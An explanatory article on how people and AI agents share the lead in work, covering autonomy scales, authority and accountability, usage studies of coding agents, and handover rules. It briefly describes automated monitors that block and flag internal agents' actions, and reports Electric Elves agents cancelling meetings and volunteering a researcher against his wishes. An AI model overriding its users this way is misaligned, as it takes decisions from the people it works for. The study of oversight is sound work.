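# Human-agent collectives: how people and AI agents share the lead in firms, markets and governments

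## What is a human-agent collective, and what does it mean to lead one?

A human-agent collective is a group of people and AI agents who act together, in which either a person or an agent may lead and the lead can change during the work. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without needing instructions for every step. The idea of human-agent collectives developed in research on emergency response and home energy, but a shop's refund desk is an equally good example.

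Suppose an agent at an online shop settles small claims and a clerk handles the disputed ones. A customer reports a cracked mug and asks for £18 back. The agent looks up the order and requests a photograph. Normally it would then pay, but the photograph shows a mug that the shop does not sell, so the agent passes the claim to the clerk. The clerk writes to the customer, learns that he attached the wrong picture, and tells the agent to pay and close the file. A handover occurs whenever the lead passes from a person to an agent or back, so this claim involved two handovers.

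### The definition and its neighbours

The computer scientist Nicholas Jennings and his co-authors gave such groups their name in 2014. They observed that in most computing, people are in charge and software supports them, but that automatic parking and algorithmic trading had already reversed this. The roles could also reverse during a job, as when a person called away to something more urgent controls the task less closely, or an agent asks for help with a situation outside its plan. In *Human-Agent Collectives*, a later set of lecture slides, Jennings summed up the definition as "neither agents, nor humans are always in charge". He added that members continually set up and manage their relationships, and that incentives move them to act, whereas a conventional organisation would rely on orders.

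This separates a collective from a tool, which waits for its user to set the next step. It also separates a collective from ordinary supervision of machines, where an operator watching a robot may let it run for hours but remains the supervisor throughout the shift.

The line between a collective and a team is harder to draw. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) lists human-agent collectives next to "human-AI teaming", "mixed-initiative interaction" and half a dozen other names for the computer as a partner. Her own account of collaboration follows the philosopher Michael Bratman. She gives the example of two flatmates cleaning a living room, who both commit to the job, agree who does what, adjust to each other and help each other if needed. A collective can require much less, and its membership is open and changes with the task. A volunteer may join a rescue effort for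 one morning, for private reasons, and leave without ever agreeing on a division of roles with the drones overhead.

The definition is verbal (a mathematical one followed in 2026), and its boundary is imprecise. Suppose a refund desk assigns each claim to an agent or a clerk by amount when it arrives, and never reassigns it. Each is in charge of some claims, so "neither is always in charge" holds in a sense, but they are just two workers with fixed jobs. The desk becomes a collective once a claim can pass from one to the other after work on it has begun.

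In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings later conceded that the 2014 framework leaves out the ethics and regulation of reducing people's autonomy and tracking their activity, and that it has no explicit account of how the group manages failures by its human or machine members.

### A disaster response, from plan to replan

Jennings and his co-authors worked out one example at length, the aftermath of a natural disaster. Emergency workers, aid organisations and local people are in the area, some of them with drones or home-made sensors. In the morning everyone registers what they can offer and which tasks they want, such as searching the streets around a school.

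A member of the group then draws up a plan that groups people, drones and supplies into teams. If that member is a planning agent, it leads at this point. Responders may accept the plan, add a stop on the way, or object that the plan left out a task more important than one it included. If a responder objects, the lead passes to them, and the agent recomputes the plan around the objection. The agent sends the new version back to the people, and the cycle repeats until they agree.

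The coordinators hand over much of the lead at the start of execution, when they send a group of drones to photograph an area and tell them not to disturb anyone until they have finished. The drones then set their own next steps. A person takes the lead again when a drone asks for help manoeuvring in a tight space to get a view of a building. The lead also shifts, though less clearly, when a drone finds something important and interrupts the responders, because the drone determines what they look at next while they decide what to do about it.

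The plan then starts to fail as responders tire, batteries run flat and more urgent tasks come in. As the effort grows to hundreds of people and drones, the coordinators rely more on agents to compute plans and assign work. The lead shifts gradually to the software because there is too much for people to work out in the time available. The coordinators take it back when they notice that the agents are misjudging something, such as how much fatigue has slowed a digging crew, and change the plan.

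All of this was a scenario. *A Disaster Response System based on Human-Agent Collectives* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2016) describes the prototype that came out of it, which the researchers tried out with over 100 users. In an earlier version, a planning agent decided which instructions to send to players in a disaster game. The players did not always comply, and the agent had no information about how tired they were, which tasks they preferred or whom they liked to work with. In response, the researchers changed the system so that the agent suggests plans and people refine them.

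An agent can be assigned to lead and still fail to do so, because its instruction does not set the next step if a tired responder ignores it. In a game Jennings describes, though, the agent's planning helped the human supervisors. The agent told each player which tasks to do and with whom, the players accepted or rejected these instructions, and a human headquarters supervised and gave advice by chat. Because the agent handled routine allocation, headquarters could attend to awkward cases, such as a responder without a suitable partner.

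### Four research problems

Jennings and his co-authors drew four research problems from the scenario. One is *flexible autonomy*, in which the agent's freedom to act without asking varies with the situation. The hard part is deciding when people need to be in control and when software should override them. Engineers have scales for grading this freedom. Jennings reports that in a field study of software that switches households between electricity tariffs, people preferred a middle setting, in which the agent makes the change and tells them about it.

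*Agile teaming* means forming groups for a task and dissolving them afterwards. The methods available in 2014 could handle tens of members, but a large emergency might involve thousands. They also took little account of people's preference for stable groups.

*Incentive engineering* is the design of rewards that lead self-interested members to do what the whole group needs. In the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge, a race set up by the American defence research agency to locate red balloons, the winning team tied the money for finding a balloon to the recruitment of more searchers, and its network spread quickly. Essentially the same scheme attracted very few volunteers to the MyHeartMap Challenge, which appealed mostly to people's wish to save heart attack patients. The contests differed in more than their participants' motives, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it suggests that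 a payment scheme that works for one crowd may not work for another.

An *accountable information infrastructure* lets people audit a mixture of sensor readings, public reports, and human and machine decisions. It relies on provenance, a record of what a result was made from, by whom and how. Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings show why this is needed with an example in which drones take aerial pictures, people and image-recognition software label them together, other people identify places that need food, and planning agents help assign the deliveries to more drones. If a food package goes missing, any of these people or machines may have made the error, and only the final output may be visible.

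### Lead, authority, control and accountability

The lead is the power, at a given moment, to set the next step and have it happen unless someone intervenes. Having the lead doesn't imply having any particular rights. In the prototype disaster system, the emergency services kept their ordinary ranks, which British responders call Gold (strategic), Silver (tactical) and Bronze (operational). But the software and the people below Gold traded the lead.

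In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A law, a contract or an organisation chart confers formal authority, while real authority depends largely on who has the information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart.

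Their model makes this exact. A principal (the superior) and an agent (in their paper, a human subordinate) each investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, the agent with probability $e$, and both probabilities rise with costly effort. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth $B$ to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, which on average brings her a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$; the closer their interests, the larger $\alpha$. Her expected payoff is

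$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, and they occur with probability $(1-E)e$.

Suppose software at a refund desk recommends a decision on each claim and a clerk must approve it. If the clerk properly examines one claim in ten ($E = 0.1$) and the software reaches a usable recommendation in nine out of ten ($e = 0.9$), its recommendation settles $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%, of all claims, although the clerk has the right to overrule every one. These figures are invented, and the model fits software only loosely. A subordinate in the model has private interests, such as his career, whereas for software $\alpha$ would have to stand for how well its instructions and training match what the shop wants. The model's explanation of rubber-stamping does carry over. A clerk who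 approves without reading need not be lazy, since an uninformed principal in the model is right to rubber-stamp when she would probably do worse by choosing blind.

At the same desk, one party can hold the lead while the other holds real authority. If the agent pays small claims by itself unless the clerk objects, the agent holds the lead and the clerk keeps formal authority over those payments. If every payment needs the clerk's approval, the clerk holds the lead at that step, since no payment goes out without that approval. But a clerk who approves payments on the agent's recommendation alone 81 times in 100 has left the real authority with the agent. A rule that a person must approve each payment therefore gives that person the lead but may change little else.

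Aghion and Tirole allow that a subordinate can hold formal authority, since a contract can give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, deny this for decisions inside a firm. They argue that the boss can always overturn such decisions, so formal authority stays at the top and delegation is informal. Their view seems to fit software better, because the shop can take back the lead it gives an agent. It can cut the agent's payment limit tomorrow, and the agent has no contract to invoke.

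Control is the ability to change the outcome in time. A clerk who reads in the evening report that a claim was wrongly paid has the right to reverse the decision, but the money has already gone. If the system holds payments for an hour and alerts the clerk to unusual ones, the clerk also has some control. How much depends on the length of the delay, the quality of the alerts, and whether the clerk can understand the claim within the hour.

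Accountability applies after someone has acted. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, someone entitled to an explanation, such as a manager, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers control a broader idea because it also includes orders, budgets and rules that steer conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to justify anything. Openness is not enough for accountability either. A complete log of the agent's payments makes no one accountable unless someone in particular has the task of examining it and acting on what it contains.

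His actors are individuals and organisations. An agent can generate reasons for a refund, but it cannot lose its job or pay a fine. When the manager asks why the shop paid out on a false claim, the clerk or whoever set the agent's limits must therefore answer. The clerk may have to justify a decision that the agent led and that went through before the clerk could use the right to stop it.

### Language-model agents in the office

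The agents in the disaster system were specialised planners, and the project behind them ran for five years across several institutions. Language models, which read and write ordinary text, made a collective much easier to assemble. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product teams, an agent needs only three parts: a model that makes the decisions, tools for looking things up or acting in other software, and written instructions.

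OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work suited to AI agents. Conventional automation checks a claim against prewritten rules, whereas a language-model agent can read the customer's explanation and respond to an exception that no rule covers. OpenAI sells these models and has an interest in the contrast, but the practical change is real enough, because much office work arrives as free text, which rule-based software handled badly.

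Handover to people also became a standard function. OpenAI suggests giving agents the ability to pass a customer-service ticket to a person, and an agent that runs into failure can halt and return control to the user. BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows* reports that the company also advises developers to have agents refer high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to people. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* describes an agent that plans and acts by itself, and adapts mid-task, within limits that people set. In the terms above, the firm keeps the formal authority while the agent temporarily takes the lead.

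Agents can also pass work to each other. In one of OpenAI's designs, a triage agent receives the customer's message and transfers the whole conversation to an order-management agent, which has its own refund tool. So the lead can move from one program to another and a refund can begin before the clerk has seen the claim.

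## How can one tell who is leading?

People working with an agent cannot always tell who is leading. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role while an agent worked, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over. Researchers therefore either rate an arrangement on a scale of autonomy, based on what its design allows each side to do, or count the approvals, interruptions and decisions in records of the work.

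### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, divided control between a person and a computer into ten levels. At level 1 the person makes and carries out every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then a shortlist, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it acts on its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, the computer does the job first, and the levels differ mainly in how far it must report back. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) summarises level 10 as full autonomy, with the computer informing the person only if it decides to.

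The lead passes from the person to the agent between levels 5 and 6, where the agent no longer needs the person's approval and the person can only object. The tariff-switching software in Jennings's field study was at about level 7, since it switched the tariff and then told the household.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a system can have different levels of automation for different parts of a job. They divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and graded each part separately. Software in an accounts office might read incoming invoices and match them to orders without help, leave the choice to pay entirely to a clerk, and then make the bank transfer automatically. It would score high on three parts and low on choosing what to do, the part most people would call the decision.

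*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a newer scale with five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to act without the user's involvement. The paper illustrates the levels with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Paying a supplier's invoice is a shorter task that shows the same differences.

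| User's role | How the office pays the invoice | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk decides what to check and makes the payment. The agent finds the purchase order when the clerk asks for it. | Everything; the agent acts only on request |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the clerk edits it. The agent matches the invoice to the order while the clerk phones the warehouse about a missing pallet. | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
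| Consultant | The agent plans and does the job, and asks the clerk along the way whether the supplier's new price is the agreed one. | Advise, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| Approver | The agent checks the invoice and prepares the payment without consulting anyone. The clerk signs it off because the amount is over a set limit. | Approve or reject consequential actions, and supply passwords or other missing items |
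| Observer | The agent checks and pays the invoice, and works around any problem by itself. | Read the log and switch the agent off |

The clerk leads at the top of the table and the agent leads at the bottom. In between, the lead shifts between them, most freely at the collaborator level, where the clerk can take over the agent's work at any moment. An office with flexible autonomy would use several rows at once. It might let the agent pay known suppliers' small invoices with the clerk as observer, require approval for large ones, and have the clerk and the agent work through a disputed one together. The level then depends more on the invoice, or the stage of handling it, than on the agent. In Hasan and colleagues' model, an agent's autonomy likewise depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration.

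Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its ability, since developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. This leaves open how to check an agent's actual level. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring autonomy by inspecting the agent's code, without running it. Feng and colleagues accept this as a first check that takes few resources, but object that code doesn't capture how the agent and user interact. They propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores too low, a standby user starts to approve and reject its actions, then gives advice, then shares the work, until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least user involvement it needs to pass.

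Under this test, an agent's level again depends partly on its ability. If a developer puts a better model into the same software, the agent will probably pass with less help and so receive a higher level, even though no one has redesigned the user's role. The test also measures how much help an agent needs, but an office may give it much more or less.

### When one level is too few

Suppose a finance manager decides which suppliers to pay this week, in what order, and what counts as a valid invoice. An agent then makes sixty payments without her involvement. She does all the long-term planning, like an operator, but during the execution she is closer to an observer. Classing her role as "consultant", halfway between the two, would misdescribe both the planning and the execution, because the agent never consults her.

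Hasan and colleagues get closer by listing four kinds of authority an agent can have: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller ones, to start new tasks without an outside trigger, and to change who takes part and under what rules. But they arrange these into five levels, so an agent gains them in a fixed order. An agent that notices an overdue invoice and opens a case for a clerk can start work it has no authority to carry out, so it fits none of the five levels. Listing which of the four kinds of authority it has would describe it better than assigning it a level. Their model is conceptual, and they illustrate it with a single tool for analysing software requirements.

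### Approvals, interruptions and long runs

Scales describe what a design permits. Much of the evidence on what people do with agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and can analyse how customers use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) made through the interface that developers use to build on Claude. These calls came from thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link them into whole jobs. To study whole jobs, they used a second source, Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, which people use almost entirely for software work.

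By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

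Automatic approvals and interruptions can rise together. A user who vets every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once approval is automatic, interrupting is the only way to redirect the agent during a run. A user who switches from vetting to watching, in effect from level 5 to level 6 of the 1978 scale, will therefore do both more often.

Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign of active monitoring but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. Selection could also matter. The accounts in this comparison all opened after 19 September 2025 and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the tool that often may have been more willing to let it run from the start. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns alone,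 which is as consistent with close attention as with none.

A user who interrupts an agent is not necessarily taking the lead either. When Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users wanted to take the next step themselves in only 7%. The agent also often returned the lead without being asked. On complex tasks it stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Counting only interruptions would miss most of the times the person got the lead back.

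The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026. The 99.9th percentile of turn length (exceeded by only one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Turn length is a weak measure of who is leading, because a faster model would finish the same work sooner and so appear less autonomous. Counting human interventions avoids this problem. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

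Outside Claude Code, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these judgements too. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that Claude sometimes detected a human who was not there, so they treat the percentages as upper limits. The difference between simple and complex tasks still makes sense, since approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

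### Who makes which decisions

None of these counts shows who decided what. A user may approve every action in a plan that the agent devised, or let the agent run for forty minutes on a plan that she wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

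On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is a milder form of the finance manager's arrangement, and a combined score would hide it. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with those shares would make 7 planning decisions and 8 execution decisions, or 30% of the total, so the agent would seem to lead. If the model had grouped the execution work into 10 larger decisions, the user's total would be 9 out of 20, or 45%, even though the user and the agent had done the same things. Even the separate shares treat all decisions of one kind as equal, although a choice of what to build can matter far more than a choice of when to stop testing it.

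The study also counted how many actions the agent took after each instruction. The average was about 10, but it was about 8 in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. The number also rose with the user's apparent expertise at the task, from about 5 actions and 600 words of output per instruction for novices to 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. The expertise rating was based partly on how precisely users framed their directions. A long run of actions can therefore mean either that the user left the planning to the agent or that she told it exactly what she wanted.

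These results depend on a model's classification of the transcripts. Anthropic compared the classifications with automatic records where it could, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions there, at least once the work is under way.

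### Who leads the research at AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

The word "leads" here has the meaning given in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The paper lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a person still makes the decisions. At level 4, "leads", AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results.

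A researcher can thus choose the task, change its direction halfway through and reject the result, and Claude still counts as having "led" it. In the five-role scheme, this researcher would be a consultant or an approver. Claude leads for long stretches between the request and the result, except when the researcher steps in. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, which puts at least 64% at level 3. With so much work at level 3, the rise since February could reflect a large change in how researchers work, or slightly less direction on many tasks that were already close to level 4. The 26% figure alone is not enough to tell which.

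The ratings are based on Anthropic's internal records, including Slack messages, and the company notes that its own models did the rating. Epoch AI calls the scale "quite subjective" even when its own researchers use it, and Anthropic's models are hardly independent judges. The ratings could be too high or too low. In the study of tool calls, Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none, and the same mistake here would make the 26% figure too low. But the index used different records, and Anthropic had reasons to welcome a high number. It sells Claude, and its chief executive had called for an industry slowdown days before, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

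The definition of "leads" assumes supervision, which is also partly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second program flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. These security checks are separate from a researcher's review of the work she asked for.

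In early September, OpenAI also shared updates on its efforts to automate research, as Ghaffary notes, but figures from different companies would be hard to compare. Suppose another company reported the share of long tasks that its agents finish without human intervention. It would exclude a task if a researcher corrected the agent even once in six hours, but that task could still count as led by the AI on Epoch AI's scale, where some correction is expected. Two companies that work in much the same way could therefore publish very different numbers.

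Outsiders have little evidence besides the companies' own figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Who chose the goal

Most of these measures start from a request that someone has already made. The Claude Code study counts "what to do" as a planning decision, but only within the session. The session's purpose often comes from elsewhere, such as a manager or a customer's complaint, and it can also come from another program. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a program that directs another step by step is an "operator" on their scale, and the user can be fully in charge with no person present. Hasan and colleagues list the authority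 to start new tasks, which comes closest to choosing a goal, but they do not measure how often agents use it.

Counting decisions also overlooks who drew up the options. Suppose the invoice agent asks the clerk whether to pay now, pay in thirty days or pay half. The clerk picks thirty days, and a count credits the decision to her. But the options did not include disputing the price, and she may not have known it had gone up. Because the agent had that information, it had much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

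Rules made earlier are even harder to see. If the finance manager decided last year that only invoices above £1,000 need approval, she determined which invoices the clerk would look at, but she doesn't appear in this week's log.

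## What makes the lead pass between person and agent during a task?

The lead commonly passes between person and agent for one of four reasons: a fixed rule requires it, the agent is too unsure to continue, a person steps in, or whoever has the lead doesn't act in time. At the refund desk, the agent might hand a clerk every claim over £200 and any photograph it can't interpret, stop whenever a clerk opens the file, and settle a claim itself if no clerk has replied by closing time.

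### Fixed rules

A fixed rule can determine which cases need a person, usually by amount, risk or type. Voice assistants, for instance, ask for confirmation before they buy anything. Ramchurn and colleagues give this as an example of developers simplifying the interaction so that people always stay in control. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a disaster-response system in which deterministic rules assign the routine tasks and send cases to human review. An AI component reorganises the group of agents when something unexpected happens, such as a second hazard that calls for a hazardous-materials coordinator. In such a system, an agent must pass on any case that a rule covers, even if the agent has misread it.

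Rules can also leave room for discretion. In Dybalova (2017), *Flexible autonomy and context in human-agent collectives*, the members of a collective write norms that specify how to pursue a goal and how much freedom each member has, and set sanctions for breaking them. Her experiments with mixed human-agent teams in the Colored Trails test-bed confirmed that norms could coordinate a team and adjust its members' autonomy to the context. Members can choose to break a norm and accept the sanction, which isn't possible with a payment limit built into the refund software.

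Fixed rules, such as a limit on the claim amount, are predictable and easy to check, but the amount is only a rough guide to whether a claim needs a person. A £250 claim is easy to settle if the courier admits losing the parcel, while a £15 claim may need a person if it is the tenth that month from the same address.

### The agent's own uncertainty

An agent can instead decide case by case, by comparing what it expects to gain from acting with what it expects to gain from holding back. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived the rule for LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and offered to make calendar entries. From the text of a message, LookOut estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then act ($A$) or not ($\neg A$), and the user either had that goal ($G$) or did not ($\neg G$), so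 there were four possible outcomes, each with a utility $u$. The expected utilities of acting and not acting are

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Setting them equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which the program should act:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}$$

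The program should act only if the probability that the person wants the action exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the loss from an unwanted action, compared with doing nothing, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a wanted action. The greater the loss, the surer the program must be before it acts.

LookOut was uncertain about what its user wanted. A refund agent usually knows what the shop wants and is uncertain whether its decision is correct, but the same reasoning applies if $p$ is the probability that the agent is right and the alternative to acting is to pass the claim to a clerk. Suppose a correct action is worth 10, a wrong one costs 50, and passing the claim on is worth 6. The agent should act only if

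$$10p - 50(1-p) > 6$$

which means $60p > 56$, so it must be at least 93.3% sure. If the clerk is busy, the claim will sit in a queue and passing it on may be worth only 2. The condition becomes $60p > 52$ and the threshold falls to 86.7%. The agent would therefore pass on a claim it is 90% sure about on a quiet morning and decide the same claim itself on a busy afternoon, although it is no better at deciding claims in the afternoon.

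How a person's busyness changes the threshold depends on which of the agent's options interrupts them. When LookOut acted, it could put a calendar window in front of someone concentrating on something else, so Horvitz has the threshold rise as the user concentrates more on another task. At the refund desk, asking interrupts the clerk, so the threshold falls when the clerk is busy.

By the same calculation, a fixed rule would do just as well if the agent were equally sure of every claim. Suppose it is always 95% sure and a mistake costs $L$. Acting is worth $9.5 - 0.05L$, which is more than 6 as long as $L$ is below 70. The shop could then tell the agent to pass a claim to a person whenever a mistake would cost more than 70. The rule works less well the more the agent's confidence varies between claims.

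LookOut could also ask the user whether to make an appointment. If the user doesn't want one, asking is less annoying than making it, but if they do, asking is less useful. The program therefore needs two probability thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.8 if they want help and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 if they want help and 0.8 if not. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%. LookOut let users set the value of each outcome or, more simply, the two thresholds.

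It could also do only part of the job. If it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to pick the day. A refund agent might fill in the order details and leave the amount blank, so the clerk takes over only the uncertain part.

### When nobody answers

An agent that uses a threshold to decide when to ask also needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. LookOut waited for a while, longer if it judged that the user probably wanted help, and then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This did little harm, since the user could still call it up by clicking an icon. An unanswered question does more harm when other people are waiting for the decision.

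In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system used in their own office at the University of Southern California. It gave each researcher an agent called Friday, which could postpone the user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. The first version of Friday learned two decision trees (branching tests derived from past examples), one for choosing what to do and the other for choosing when to ask the user. When it asked about a meeting, it waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday decided by itself after five minutes without a reply.

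This was an improvement, but some of the failures were dramatic. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, again after a time-out.

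Scerri and colleagues blame rigid, one-off handovers. An agent that hands over a decision and waits depends completely on the person's reply, but one that acts at once may decide badly. The time-out returned the lead to Friday after five minutes, whether or not Friday could decide well. The researchers propose transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers that can also include changes to the arrangements with other people. In their notation, $H(5)A$ means that the human has five minutes to decide before the agent decides instead. $D$ is a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting, so in $HDHA$ the agent asks, postpones, asks again and then acts.

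The agent chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. For "ask person $e$ until time $T$, then act", this is

$$EU_{eA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_e(t) - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability density of an answer arriving at time $t$, $Q_e$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the person's and the agent's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the cost of having waited until then. The first term covers the cases in which the person answers in time and the second those in which the agent has to decide.

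A simplified version, in whole minutes, shows how the agent finds $T$. Suppose a person's answer is worth 6, the agent's own decision is worth 3, and the chance of an answer is 20% in any minute. Each minute of waiting then gives a 20% chance of gaining 3, an expected gain of 0.6. But waiting also loses 0.1 in the first minute, 0.2 in the second, 0.3 in the third and so on. The agent should wait through the first five minutes, when the loss is 0.5 or less per minute. It is indifferent about the sixth, when the loss is exactly 0.6, and after that it should act.

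In this example, asking and then acting after five minutes is worth about 4.2, compared with 3 for acting at once and 3.5 for waiting as long as it takes. If each minute of waiting instead reduced the value by a constant 0.1, the agent should never take the lead back, because another minute would always add more value than it took away. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so a time-out isn't always an improvement.

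A 20% chance of a reply per minute means an average wait of five minutes, which was also the average for Electric Elves users at a workstation. Users contacted on a handheld device took an hour on average, which means roughly a one-in-sixty chance of a reply per minute. At that rate, the first minute of waiting would bring an expected gain of only 0.05, less than the loss from the delay, so the agent should act at once or find a way to get more time. The five-minute time-out was reasonable for a minor meeting and a user in the office, but it failed because Friday applied it regardless of where the user was or how serious its own mistake would be.

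The second version of Friday recalculated the best strategy as the user moved around and the meeting approached. It used a Markov decision process, a model for choosing the best action in each state based on what may follow. It also penalized each further postponement more heavily and ruled out a fourth, which prevented another run of 50 postponements. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of these delays without asking. The catastrophic errors did not recur, and the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early.

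This is good evidence that the second version worked better than the first in that office. But the designers were among the users and had no comparison group. People also adapted to the software. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

The researchers also found a case where the elaborate method was unnecessary. The system ran auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting, and either the agent or the human team leader could close the bidding. Because these auctions were much alike, three lines of code that asked the leader and then acted replaced the elaborate method. On past auctions, this code closed the bidding within a few hours of when the elaborate method had. A fixed rule is enough when response times, the harm from waiting and the quality of decisions hardly change from case to case.

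Users could add their own rules on top of the calculation. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in certain situations, such as when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would answer. Users had information about themselves that the model lacked, and they could supply it more easily as a rule than as a probability.

### Learning when to pass a case on

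The agent's designers can also train it to decide when to hand over. In *learning to defer*, a model learns the task and the handover rule together, from past cases that record both the correct answer and what the person decided. For each case, let $m$ be the model's answer, $h$ the person's and $y$ the correct one. Let $r$ be 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it, and let $c$ be the cost of the person's time. Training tries to minimise the total of

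$$(1-r)\,[m \neq y] + r\,([h \neq y] + c)$$

where each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The best rule is to pass the case on when the person's chance of being right, minus $c$, is higher than the model's. Because the two parts learn together, the model can also concentrate on the cases it will keep.

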